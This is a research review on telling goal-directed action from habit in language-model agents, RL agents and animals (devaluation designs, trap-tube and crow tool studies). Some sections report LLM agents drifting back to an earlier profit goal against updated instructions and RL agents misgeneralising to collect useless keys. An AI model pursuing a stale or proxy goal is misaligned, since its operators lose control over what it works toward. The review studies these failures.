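In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how to run outcome devaluation on a language-model agent, but they have not run the experiment. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, which some psychiatric researchers attribute to weak goal-directed control and others to excessively strong habits. The same design would be useful for testing agents that operate tools.

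Two identical copies of the agent would first earn rewards for responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either silently, through a separate phase in which the outcome earns nothing, or by announcing that it no longer has any value. The silent version resembles the rat experiments, and the announced version resembles many of the experiments on people. In the silent version, the agent would have to encounter the worthless outcome without performing the response that used to earn it, because otherwise the separate phase would just be retraining.

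The copies would then choose without feedback. If a copy kept responding for the worthless outcome, two further tests would help explain why. One asks whether it knows which response earns which outcome. The other silences the internal pathway that links the cue directly to the response, and checks whether the copy's choices now follow the new value. The two accounts make these predictions:

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
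|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | Both copies keep responding, to a similar degree | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the direct pathway | The copy still responds for the worthless outcome | The copy's choices follow the new value |

The silencing test may be impossible for now. It requires a pathway that researchers can separate from the rest of the network, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current language models rarely have one.

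### Patterns a model could have read about

Unlike rats, a language model has probably read about devaluation experiments. Its training text describes how people and animals respond when a reward loses its value, and how habits grow with practice. The model might therefore produce the expected pattern by extrapolating from that text, rather than through the process the experiment was meant to reveal. This is Schulz and Scheuber's main concern, and they propose two controls.

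As a control, at least two models from other developers read the same input as the agent under test and predict the result, both for a person and for a model. If they predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish the process of interest from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes in a person's score. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the process is absent, because a model that had it would give the same answers.

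A forecast needs an input that other models can read, so it does not suit a change that training has made to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The second control, a told copy, covers that case by giving the model as it was before training a description of the training history in its input. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the training may have added nothing that a description could not supply. If it doesn't, the experimenter must also show that the copy can use such a description in another task, because a small model may fail to use what it reads.

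Schulz and Scheuber think forecasts may well predict the excess-habit pattern in the first two tests of the devaluation design, because texts about habits describe it. The silencing test avoids this problem because it changes the network but keeps the input the same, so forecasts extrapolated from the input predict no difference.

The worry applies less to whether an action depends on a goal. Suppose an agent has learned that one arbitrary button earns coins and another earns gems, and then reads that gems are worthless. It can't tell which button to leave alone from general knowledge of devaluation experiments. It has to combine the new value of gems with what it knows about the buttons. A copy that was told what the buttons do, instead of being trained on them, would have to do the same to choose correctly. Its success could therefore show that the result didn't require training, but not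 that the choice wasn't goal-directed.

### Copies that receive the same rewards

A drop in responding after a reward is devalued is evidence of goal-directed action only if it comes from what the agent learned about the link between response and reward. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a way to vary only that link. It adapts a classic experiment in which two dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one could end them by pressing a panel. Schulz used two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

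In the first experiment, pairs of copies played a text game in which each copy chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other, the yoked copy, received whatever reward the first copy received, regardless of its own choices. Across the eight pairs, the copies that controlled the reward chose B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The copies in each pair had therefore received the same rewards but practised different responses.

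The second experiment removed that difference. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, and both copies trained on the same sequences in the same order. Each copy received two rewards in every batch of eight games. One copy always received them after the answers B and then A, while its twin received them regardless of the answers. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on the answers later learned a new task faster than its twin.

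This result concerns the speed of later learning and does not show whether either copy acts for a goal. But a devaluation test could use the same kind of pair. Only one copy can learn a link between response and reward from this training, so only that copy should respond less when the reward loses its value. If both copies responded less by the same amount, something else must have caused the drop, such as a general reaction to being told that a reward was worthless.

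### Agents told to switch goals

Other researchers have tested language-model agents by changing their goal after they have pursued another one for a while. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents used tools to check the fund and to buy and sell shares. Their main goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but their instructions told them to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal. They were told to return to reducing emissions once the fund met a stated condition, such as reaching a certain size.

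The researchers made sure that each agent had more than 95% of its portfolio in profit-oriented shares by the end of the first phase, which lasted up to 64 trading quarters. Then they watched it for ten more quarters and calculated two scores, using a baseline run in which the same model pursued the emissions goal from the start:

- *Drift through actions* is the share of the available budget that the agent put into low-emission shares in the baseline run, minus that share after the switch. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.
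- *Drift through inaction* is the share of the final portfolio still in profit-oriented shares, minus the same share in the baseline run.

A negative result counts as zero on either score.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. More of the old behaviour persisted after longer first phases, but the amount varied greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift through actions in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters it kept only slightly too many of the old shares in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares after the switch but kept more of the old ones as the first phase grew longer. The agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones, although they were instructed to sell.

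Arike and colleagues ran further experiments to test why the old behaviour persisted. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random text. The more of this text the agent had in its history, the worse it did at its task afterwards. This suggests that the agents tended to repeat the kind of reply they saw in their own history. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

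An agent that fails to switch goals is not necessarily acting out of habit. It had to check the fund with a tool to learn that the condition had been met, so it may not have noticed. Keeping a share also requires no action, so it is poor evidence that the agent was repeating a learned response. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The baseline runs partly address this by measuring how well each model could buy low-emission shares. But the agents started those runs with no shares, so they did not have to sell a large portfolio built for another purpose. However, Arike and colleagues found evidence that the growing complexity of the portfolios could not fully explain the unsold shares.

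The models in this study are several generations old. The researchers advise against using their test to compare newer models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already came close to a perfect score.

### When following a new goal is itself a learned response

An agent that switches successfully may still only be chaining learned responses. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a new instruction may act as a cue for a new set of responses. "Reduce emissions" might prompt the agent to buy shares in solar companies, just as an open door prompts an agent to walk through it. The agent would change its behaviour at once without representing what the purchases achieve.

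*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) shows how closely a model can follow a stated change in a very simple task. Two models had to choose one of six action codes. They made no errors when they saw only the information that determined the right answer, and that information contained a code. When Jia replaced this information with the corresponding information from an unrelated case, GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong information about 96% of the time and Qwen3-max about 53%. The models could succeed by reading a code and repeating it, and Jia does not claim that they are agents with goals.

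A change of goal is better evidence if the message names an outcome and leaves the agent to work out the action. Suppose an agent has learned through its own attempts that a red key leads to a coin and a blue key to a gem, with the colours assigned at random. It then reads that gems are worthless. No earlier instruction connects this message with the blue key, so the agent has to use what it learned about where that key leads in order to leave it behind.

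The choice meets both criteria even if the agent has only learned a general rule to avoid actions that lead to worthless things. To apply that rule, the agent must represent what the blue key leads to and what the gem is now worth.

Silent devaluation also removes the message telling the agent that the goal has changed. The experimenter can place the agent next to a gem, with no key or door involved, and let it find that the gem no longer gives a reward. If the agent does not pick up the blue key on its next run, it cannot be obeying an instruction.

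The test is harder still when one tool serves two goals. If the same key opens both the coin's door and the gem's door, and gems lose their value, the agent should still take the key but go to the coin's door. An agent that had learned to stop whenever something loses its value would leave the key.

Only the first choice after each change counts, and an agent choosing at random between two doors would be right half the time. The experimenter therefore needs many copies of the agent, each trained with its own random pairing of doors and rewards. If ten copies chose at random, the chance that all ten would pick the right door is 1 in 1,024.

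## What does it show when the tool stops working or is no longer needed?

Changing the goal shows whether an agent's choice depends on the current value of an outcome. To find out what the agent represents about the tool, an experimenter has to keep the goal the same and change what the tool does. In this kind of test, called a transition change, an action or tool leads to something different, but the outcomes keep their value. This is a harder test than devaluation for an agent with a successor representation, because its stored predictions are wrong once the tool works differently.

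An agent that relies on stored values learns differently when a tool stops working than when it is no longer needed. If the key no longer fits the lock, the agent can't open the door and gets no reward, so the value of fetching the key falls over the next few trips. If the door is already open, the agent fetches the key, walks through and gets its reward as usual, so the stored value of fetching the key stays high and the agent may keep fetching it for a long time.

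### Pushing food past a trap

The best-known animal test of this kind is the trap-tube, which Visalberghi and Limongelli gave to capuchin monkeys in a 1994 study. Food lies inside a clear horizontal tube, and the animal has to push it out with a stick. The tube's floor has a hole in the middle, with a closed trap beneath it. If the animal pushes the food over the hole, the food falls in and the animal loses it.

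An animal that foresees the food falling into the trap will push it the other way, but so will an animal that follows a simple rule. When the trap is in the middle of the tube and the food lies next to it, putting the stick into the end farther from the food always works. The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how experimenters removed this distance cue by moving the trap to one side and putting the food in the middle. An animal could then always succeed with another rule, pushing the food away from the trap. Either rule could be one link in a response chain, with the look of the tube as the cue for choosing an end.

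Experimenters then turned the tube over, so the trap pointed upwards and could not catch anything. The review reports that chimpanzees still tended to push the food away from it. The only capuchin to master the original tube also did not cope with a trap rotated by 180 degrees, which *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* counts as a failure of transfer.

"Failure" is an odd word for continuing to avoid the trap when it is on top, because the food comes out whichever end the animal uses. An animal that understood that the trap was harmless would have no reason to change ends, and an animal following a rule would not change either, so continued avoidance fits both explanations. If the animals had started to choose ends at random, that would have suggested that their earlier choices depended on what the trap did.

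### Two traps in one tube

Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, call the usual control "conceptually flawed" and instead use a tube with a trap on each side of the food. The traps look similar, but only one can catch the food. Rooks can't use the rule of pushing away from the trap to choose a direction, and a wrong choice loses the food. Seven of eight rooks quickly solved the task, although rooks are not tool users.

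The design also works without a stick. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, the experimenters put handles on the tube so dogs could tilt it and roll the food out of one end.

An animal can still solve a two-trap tube by learning through trial and error what the harmless trap looks like, so experimenters then test it on new tubes where the familiar cues are missing or misleading. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, found that three of six crows solved the first tube and kept avoiding the trap when the arbitrary features associated with success were removed.

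The same crows failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base. Food pushed into the hole without a base would have dropped through to where the bird could get it. The crows had apparently learned that food pushed into a hole is lost, but not that the base holds it. This failure is more informative than avoidance of an inverted trap, because the crows lost their food when they chose wrong.

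Other species have also done poorly when the task changed. In *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, Tebbich, Seed and colleagues gave rooks a single-trap tube that the birds could operate without handling a tool. Three of seven birds solved it, but none passed either of two new versions. Four species of great ape failed to apply what they had learned from one trap problem to another that worked the same way. Parrots have failed most versions of the task, and the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* warns that a simple habit, such as always choosing one side, can hide whatever an animal understands.

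New Caledonian crows have done better with another tool. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), crows dropped objects into tubes to raise the water level. They preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, and solid objects to hollow ones. They failed when they had to account for the tube's width, and when a U-shaped apparatus gave counter-intuitive results. Within these limits, the crows chose between tools partly by what the tools do.

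### Povinelli's objection

Daniel Povinelli argues that no version of these tasks can show that an animal understands hidden causes. He thinks animals track relations they can perceive, such as the path of an unsupported object, and that this gives no reason to think they represent gravity. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, report a test with seven chimpanzees that were expert tool users. The apes could use a hook, a looped rope, or an untied rope to drag in a block of wood carrying food. The untied rope worked only if they held both ends.

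Povinelli and Henley say that perceptual relations would explain any result they could have obtained. An experimenter has to assume that a new task is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that the animal cannot rely on how those tasks looked. They think nobody has a principled way to tell when a task meets both conditions. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) acknowledge in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* how strong the perceptual account can be. If evolution has prepared animals to notice the features that usually go with an object's function, behaviour based on those features could look very much like behaviour based on physical knowledge.

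The two-trap tube answers the narrower complaint that avoiding a harmless trap is uninformative, but not this broader one. However, goal-directed action does not require an understanding of gravity. A crow meets both the belief and the desire criteria if it represents that food pushed into a hole disappears, and chooses an end because it wants the food. Povinelli and Henley themselves say that perceptual representations can support intelligent, goal-directed behaviour. Their objection leaves open whether the crow represents the outcome of its push or has only learned which end to use when the tube looks a certain way.

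### A trap-tube for artificial agents

Wenke, Saunders and colleagues built a trap-tube task for reinforcement-learning agents in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019). The agent moved around a 12-by-12 grid and could grasp and carry a tool. Food lay inside a tube with an exit on one side and a trap on the other. The agent couldn't enter the tube, so it had to use the tool to push the food out through the exit. It earned a reward of 1 if it reached the food within 50 steps and nothing otherwise. The trap only blocked the food, so pushing the wrong way wasted time but didn't lose the food.

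Wenke and colleagues took three kinds of change from research on animals:

- *Perceptual* changes varied the positions of the objects, the orientation of the tool and the size and orientation of the tube.
- *Structural* changes gave new colours to everything except the agent and the food, so the agent might have to find out by trying which side let the food through.
- *Symbolic* changes swapped the appearance of the tool with that of another object, such as part of the tube.

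In the first experiment, five agents trained on a single layout using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy directly from reward. None of them solved the task with PPO alone. All five solved it when they also earned a bonus for exploring, after 102,000 attempts on average. They then failed every changed version, except when the random changes reproduced the original layout.

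In the second experiment, new agents trained on layouts that combined all three kinds of change. They solved the following shares of the test tasks:

| Changes in the test | PPO | PPO with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0% | 2% |
| Structural | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Perceptual and structural | 0% | 0% |
| Perceptual and symbolic | 7% | 29.7% |
| Structural and symbolic | 19.4% | 33.1% |
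| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

We can learn little about goals from the first result, because an agent that has seen only one layout can succeed with a fixed list of moves and has had no chance to learn what a tool does in general. In the second result, strangely, the agents did well only when the tool swapped its appearance with something else. The swap may have made some tasks easier. In the example Wenke and colleagues illustrate, the tool takes the place of part of the tube, and the agent moves the tool aside and walks to the food.

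Training was short, and Wenke and colleagues thought the same agents might solve the tasks with more computing power. The scores are best read as a record of what one type of agent could do in 2019.

### More keys than chests

A change can also leave a tool working but make extra copies of it useless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests. The agents picked up keys by walking over them and earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

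In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and left the remaining chests closed.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They suggest that the agents had learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests occasionally. During training, keys were more common than rewards and correlated with them, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

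The same behaviour could also arise if keys had become conditioned reinforcers, having come before reward so often that approaching a key had a high value of its own. The agents' attempts to collect pictures of keys fit this explanation well, since the pictures look like keys but cannot open anything. Collecting extra keys did delay the reward from the last chest, but only slightly, and the agents had never before been in a maze where a key was useless.

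*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a similar example in which the harm is clearer. Its agents collected apples in a grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained only in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agents trained on short episodes then collected more shields, and therefore fewer apples, than agents trained on the full 200 steps.

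Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much experience with useless keys an agent needs to stop misgeneralising. They trained agents mostly on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, mixed in varying shares of mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, and tested them on the second type. With ordinary training, the agents kept misgeneralising until the second type made up about 10% of the training mazes.

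They explain this failure mathematically. Suppose the total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and mazes with too many keys make up 1% of training. If an agent fails completely in these mazes but does as well as possible in all the others, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops once an agent comes within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent.

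Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to correct this by choosing training mazes where the agent had high regret. Regret is the best possible reward in a maze minus the reward the agent got. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret where chests are scarce, so it is trained on more of those mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, their most flexible method prevented misgeneralisation even when mazes with scarce chests initially made up 1 in 100,000. When they estimated it from the highest reward achieved so far, the same method did worse than ordinary training in this environment. Agents rarely got a high reward by chance where chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low and understated their regret.

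These results are useful to developers, but they limit what a later test can show. An agent trained on many mazes with too many keys may have learned to stop collecting them once it holds a few. It would then pass the keys-and-chests test without working out what another key would achieve. The test is informative only if training did not already reward the agent for ignoring useless tools.

### A language model and a useless key

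*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, in a grid world much like the one with the key and the door. The researchers (Arghal, Chen and colleagues) told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At every step, they gave it the whole grid as text, and it chose to move up, down, left or right.

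The researchers first tested navigation without keys. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes.

They then changed the grids without making them easier or harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping their rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. In 300 pairs of original and changed grids, neither the success rate nor the share of optimal moves differed significantly, and the effects were small. The model was therefore probably not relying on a preferred direction or a memorised route. A simple rule of stepping towards the goal and around walls would pass the same test, so the result does not show that the model planned.

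The experiments with keys used three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent needed the key. The second had a key but no door. The third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one, and a matching control grid had no key. The agent picked up a key by stepping on its square, and the door opened when the agent moved next to it with the key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
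|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for the door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the grid without a door, 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conclude that the model handles necessary subgoals reliably, but objects that look like goals influence it even when useless.

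The perfect score when the key was needed is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The instructions explained that a key opens a door, and said that if a door blocks the path, the agent must first go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door. The model could follow these steps without working out for itself that it needed the key to get through the door.

The two-path result has the same weakness as the inverted trap. The paths were equally short, so picking up the key added no steps. A rate of 67.3% would suggest a preference if the agent would otherwise have taken each path half the time. The study does not report how often the agent took the same path in the control grid, so it may have favoured that path for some other reason.

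The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is also too small to mean much. The researchers ran about 100 pairs and gave no significance test for the key experiments. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the drop.

The grid without a door gives better evidence, because a detour to the key breaks the instruction to take as few steps as possible. But the 75% covers only the non-optimal moves, which were fewer than 3% of all moves. It should also be compared with chance. On an open grid, about half of all random moves would bring the agent closer to the key, and walls could raise or lower that share.

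### Why the model went to the key

The model left the key alone in 83% of runs without a door, so its behaviour depended on more than the sight of a key. However, it might have learned to fetch a key when it sees both a key and a door, and to walk to the goal when it sees no door. A grid with a locked door that does not block the way to the goal would distinguish this learned response from planning. A planning agent would ignore both objects, whereas an agent that responds to the door would fetch the key.

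The researchers suggest that the model's training text links keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the instructions. An experimenter could test this by calling the same object a pebble and explaining that a pebble opens the door. If the model made fewer detours for a useless pebble than for a useless key, the word "key" would be at least part of the cause.

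The instructions may also have misled the model. Even for grids without a door, they included a passage, marked as important, saying that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. If the model interpreted this as an order to fetch the key, the detour served the goal as the model interpreted it. Removing the passage from the instructions for grids without a door would show whether it contributes to the detour.

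Curiosity is a less convincing explanation. An agent that could see only part of the grid might sensibly take a key in case it found a locked door later. This model had the rules and a view of the whole grid, so the key could not become useful. It might still have picked up the key because that seemed harmless, especially when the key lay on one of the two shortest paths.

The results best fit an agent that usually heads for the goal but has a weak bias towards keys. Such an agent would nearly always succeed and would ignore the key in most runs, but would occasionally move towards it by mistake. The bias could come from the association with games, so the two explanations are compatible. The study tested only one small model, at low reasoning effort, and a stronger model or longer reasoning might remove the bias.

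### Making a useless tool costly

A test with a useless tool can distinguish goal-directed action from a chain of learned responses only if using the tool has a drawback that matters to the agent's goal. If fetching an unneeded key has no drawback, a planning agent has no reason to leave it behind. The agent must also be able to see the drawback before it chooses.

Measuring how the agent's choices change as the detour gets longer is more informative than testing a single detour. Suppose a goal-directed agent has a mild bias toward picking up a key, so that it takes the key in 67% of runs when this adds no steps, and each extra step halves the odds. It would then pick up the key in 33% of runs at two extra steps, 11% at four and 3% at six. An agent that fetches keys only because it sees them would keep doing so at about the same rate, however long the detour.

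The key's distance from the agent can confound this comparison. A distant key may be a weaker cue than a nearby one, so an agent running a response chain might also fetch it less often. To avoid this, the experimenter can keep the key in the same place and move a wall beyond it to lengthen the route from the key to the goal. The key then looks equally close in every grid, and the agent has to consider the rest of the route to recognize that the detour has become longer.

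## Do hidden steps and shortcuts reveal a plan?

If a screen hides the door in the grid world, an agent running a response chain may stall because its next cue is missing, while a planning agent can continue because it represents the door without seeing it. Some chains will still work with the next step hidden. The agent might wander until it comes across a familiar cue, or it might have learned to turn left once it holds the key, with the key itself serving as the cue. Experimenters detect wandering by adding a distractor, a second apparatus that a wandering agent would be just as likely to try, and they detect fixed routes by moving the steps around between trials. Some also include shortcut trials, in which an intermediate step has become unnecessary and a planning agent should skip it.

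Three studies of New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, show how far such designs can go.

### Using a tool to get a tool

Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven captive crows problems that needed up to three tools in a row. In the hardest, the tool on the table was too short to reach the food. The crow had to use it to pull out a longer tool, use that to pull out the longest, and then use the longest to get the food.

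Before the first experiment, three crows had pulled tools out of the apparatus with their beaks and used them to get food. Three others had seen only empty tool tubes. All three experienced crows used one tool to get another on the first trials that required it, and one of them, Betty, solved the three-tool problem on all three of her attempts. She is unlikely to have found the sequence by trial and error in so few attempts.

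The inexperienced crows got no food on their first trials that needed more than one tool. With extra trials, one crow, Barry, solved 7 of 18 two-tool problems. Another, Kenny, never used one tool to get a second, even after 77 extra trials. Training on each element helped, as it had for Epstein's pigeons, but Barry solved some two-tool problems without it.

The second experiment used a new apparatus and three crows, including a newcomer called Corbeau. During familiarisation the frames contained food and stones but never tools. Corbeau still pulled out a tool on the first trial that required one. Wimpenny and colleagues argue that chaining can't easily explain this, because he had never learned to connect the frame with tools. However, the frame had contained food before, so he had already got food by poking into it. The three crows also didn't get food with an extracted tool straight away,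 first succeeding on the fourth, fifth and seventh trials that required it.

Crows also collected tools in control trials without food, when a planning crow had no reason to. In the first experiment only one experienced crow, Uék, faced this control, and she pulled out tools on every trial and poked them into the empty food tube. In the second experiment the crows probed the food container less often when it was empty, but each of them put an extracted tool into it at least once.

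The crows' choices depended partly on the problem. The deeper the food lay, the more often they went for a tool before trying for the food. Two of the three picked longer tools than chance would predict, though many of those tools were still too short. All three eventually solved the three-tool problem, but only Uék ever did so without a mistake. Wimpenny and colleagues conclude that the crows were not probing at random, but that there is no firm evidence of human-like planning.

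### Three steps around a screen

In Wimpenny's experiments the tools and the food were in the open or behind clear plastic and mesh, so the next cue was always nearby. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) put each step in its own compartment around a wooden screen, so that a crow could see into only one compartment at a time.

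The crows had learned to use two devices. One was a horizontal tube, and the crows used a stick to pull out its contents. The other was a box with a platform that collapsed and released the contents when a stone fell on it. At the start of each trial, the crow had one minute to look into all the compartments. The experimenter then placed the first tool in a small fourth compartment, and the crow picked it up within 15 seconds.

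In the first experiment's stick condition, the crow started with a stick. One compartment held a tube containing a stone, another held a tube containing a second stick, and the last held a platform with meat. The crow had to use the stick to get the stone, ignore the second stick, and drop the stone on the platform. The stone condition reversed the tools' roles, so the crow had to use a stone to release a stick, ignore a second stone, and use the stick to get meat from a tube.

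The second experiment mixed these trials with shortcut trials, in which the crow started with a stone and the meat was on a platform. The other two devices held sticks, which were useless for getting the meat. The crow had to take the stone straight to the meat.

In the third experiment, both intermediate devices held the same tool, and the crow had to choose the device that its first tool could operate. To pass a condition, a crow needed 16 correct trials out of 20.

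| Experiment | Crows tested | Crows that passed | How they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stick condition | 14 | 11 | Four of the 11 that began with this condition passed with five errors or fewer |
| 1, stone condition | 14 | 4 | Two passed within 40 trials, the others on trials 43 and 46 |
| 2, mixed with shortcuts | 8 | 4 | They passed after 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials |
| 3, stick condition | 3 | 3 | They scored 18, 17 and 16 in the first 20 trials |
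| 3, stone condition | 3 | 1 | None passed in the first 20 trials, one within 60 |

Gruber and colleagues call this the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead while using tools. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* repeats the claim.

### Sixteen out of twenty

A crow guessing between two options in exactly 20 trials would get at least 16 right about 0.6% of the time (6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences). These crows could have 40 trials, and the trial counts at which they passed suggest that any 20 in a row could qualify. Forty trials contain 21 such runs, which gives a guessing crow more opportunities to pass. Because the runs overlap, the chance of passing rises only about sixfold, to 3.5%. It rises a little further because a crow that did well in its last ten trials got ten more.

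Luck still doesn't explain the results. If all 14 crows in the first experiment had guessed, we would expect about 0.5 passes in each condition, but Gruber and colleagues observed 11 in one and 4 in the other. A guessing crow could also have failed in other ways, such as by taking its first tool straight to the food.

Learning during the test is a more serious problem. Every correct trial ended with meat, so a crow that passed on trial 43 had been rewarded many times for the right choice. Throughout the stick condition, the correct tube was the one with the stone in it. The stone's position changed, but a crow could pass by learning a simple rule, to go where it had last seen the stone, without representing what the stone was for.

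The crows that passed with few errors are harder to explain this way, although they had a lot of training beforehand. They had first learned which tool works in which device, and then learned to choose a tool for a device they could not see. They made an average of 8 errors before they mastered this second step with both tools in one compartment, and another 30.7 when the tools were in separate compartments.

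This training makes the evidence for memory quite good. In 2017 crows were allowed to carry a tool to one device, look at it, and walk on to another. When Gruber and colleagues excluded the trials in which crows did this, two crows still chose correctly in 12 of 14 and 14 of 18 trials. In 2018 they counted looking and walking on as an error, and two crows scored 20 and 16 out of 20. At least four crows therefore remembered what was behind the screen and where. A plan requires that memory, but so does a learned response to something the crow saw a few seconds earlier.

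The mixed trials in the second experiment should have ruled out the rule of going where the stone is. But the pass mark covered all three trial types together, and only about 7 of every 20 trials were shortcuts. A crow that got the other 13 right could pass with only 3 correct shortcuts. The crow that had scored 20 out of 20 in the first experiment failed this one.

### Sticks go in tubes

Jennifer Vonk published a reply within months. Vonk (2019), in *Sticks and stones*, accepts that the crows kept several parts of the problem in mind when they could not see them all. She doubts that they imagined a future state, because past rewards could have guided every choice:

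- In the first experiment, a crow could follow the rule of fetching whichever tool it didn't already have.
- In the shortcut trials, using a stone on a platform with food had earned food directly, whereas releasing a stick never had. The food platform therefore had the strongest pull.
- In the third experiment, the crow only had to know that sticks go in tubes and stones go in platforms.

Her account of the third experiment is the most damaging. A crow with a stick in its beak had only one tube available, and the stick belonged in a tube, so the crow didn't need to consider what it would do with the stone inside.

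A weakness of this explanation is that it needs a different rule or association for each experiment, and Vonk proposed these after seeing the results. The stone conditions were also much harder than the stick conditions, whereas the explanation predicts that they should be equally easy, because a crow with a stone also had only one kind of device to look for.

The planning account doesn't predict this difference either. Gruber and colleagues suggest that handling a stone may take more attention, because crows use sticks in the wild but not stones. A simpler explanation is that the crows may have been less sure of what a stone does, which would make them do worse in the stone conditions whether they planned or followed learned responses. This is consistent with an experiment in *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans*, where crows chose the right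 tool for a stick device more often than chance, but not for a stone device when the researchers analysed that device's results alone.

A control from Wimpenny's study would have helped separate the two accounts. In all three of Gruber's experiments, there was meat at the end. If the crow had sometimes found the last device empty during its inspection, a crow that was planning would have had no reason to fetch the next tool, while one drawn by the match between stick and tube would have fetched it anyway.

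### Choosing for a device seen earlier

The crows in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* had to choose a tool for a device that would stay out of sight for another ten minutes. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier planning studies, registered the experiment in advance.

Each crow watched a baited device for a minute. Five minutes later, in a different compartment, it could choose one of five objects: a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. After ten more minutes it could return to the device with its choice. The crows first learned this routine with a tube that needed the stick. In the test the device was either a platform that needed the stone or a dispenser that needed the hook, so the stick, which had earned the most food during training, was always wrong.

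Only four of nine crows completed the training. They each had ten test trials and chose the right tool 9, 7, 7 and 3 times. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would get 7 or more right less than 0.1% of the time. If the crows had already learned to ignore the ball and the apple, the chance would be about 2%. The test was short, and the researchers found no sign of learning during it.

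This result answers some of the objections to Gruber's study, because no single tool was always right and the delay was far longer. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, argue that animals retain recent events as memory traces that fade within seconds to minutes. Such a trace could easily serve as a cue 15 seconds after a crow has looked behind a screen, but it less plausibly explains a choice made after five minutes.

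However, the crows had already learned each pairing of tool and device. A crow could have taken the stone because it remembered a platform, without thinking of going back. The researchers consider associative learning unlikely but acknowledge that they can't completely rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow then took the apple, its choice would depend on what the stone could still achieve.

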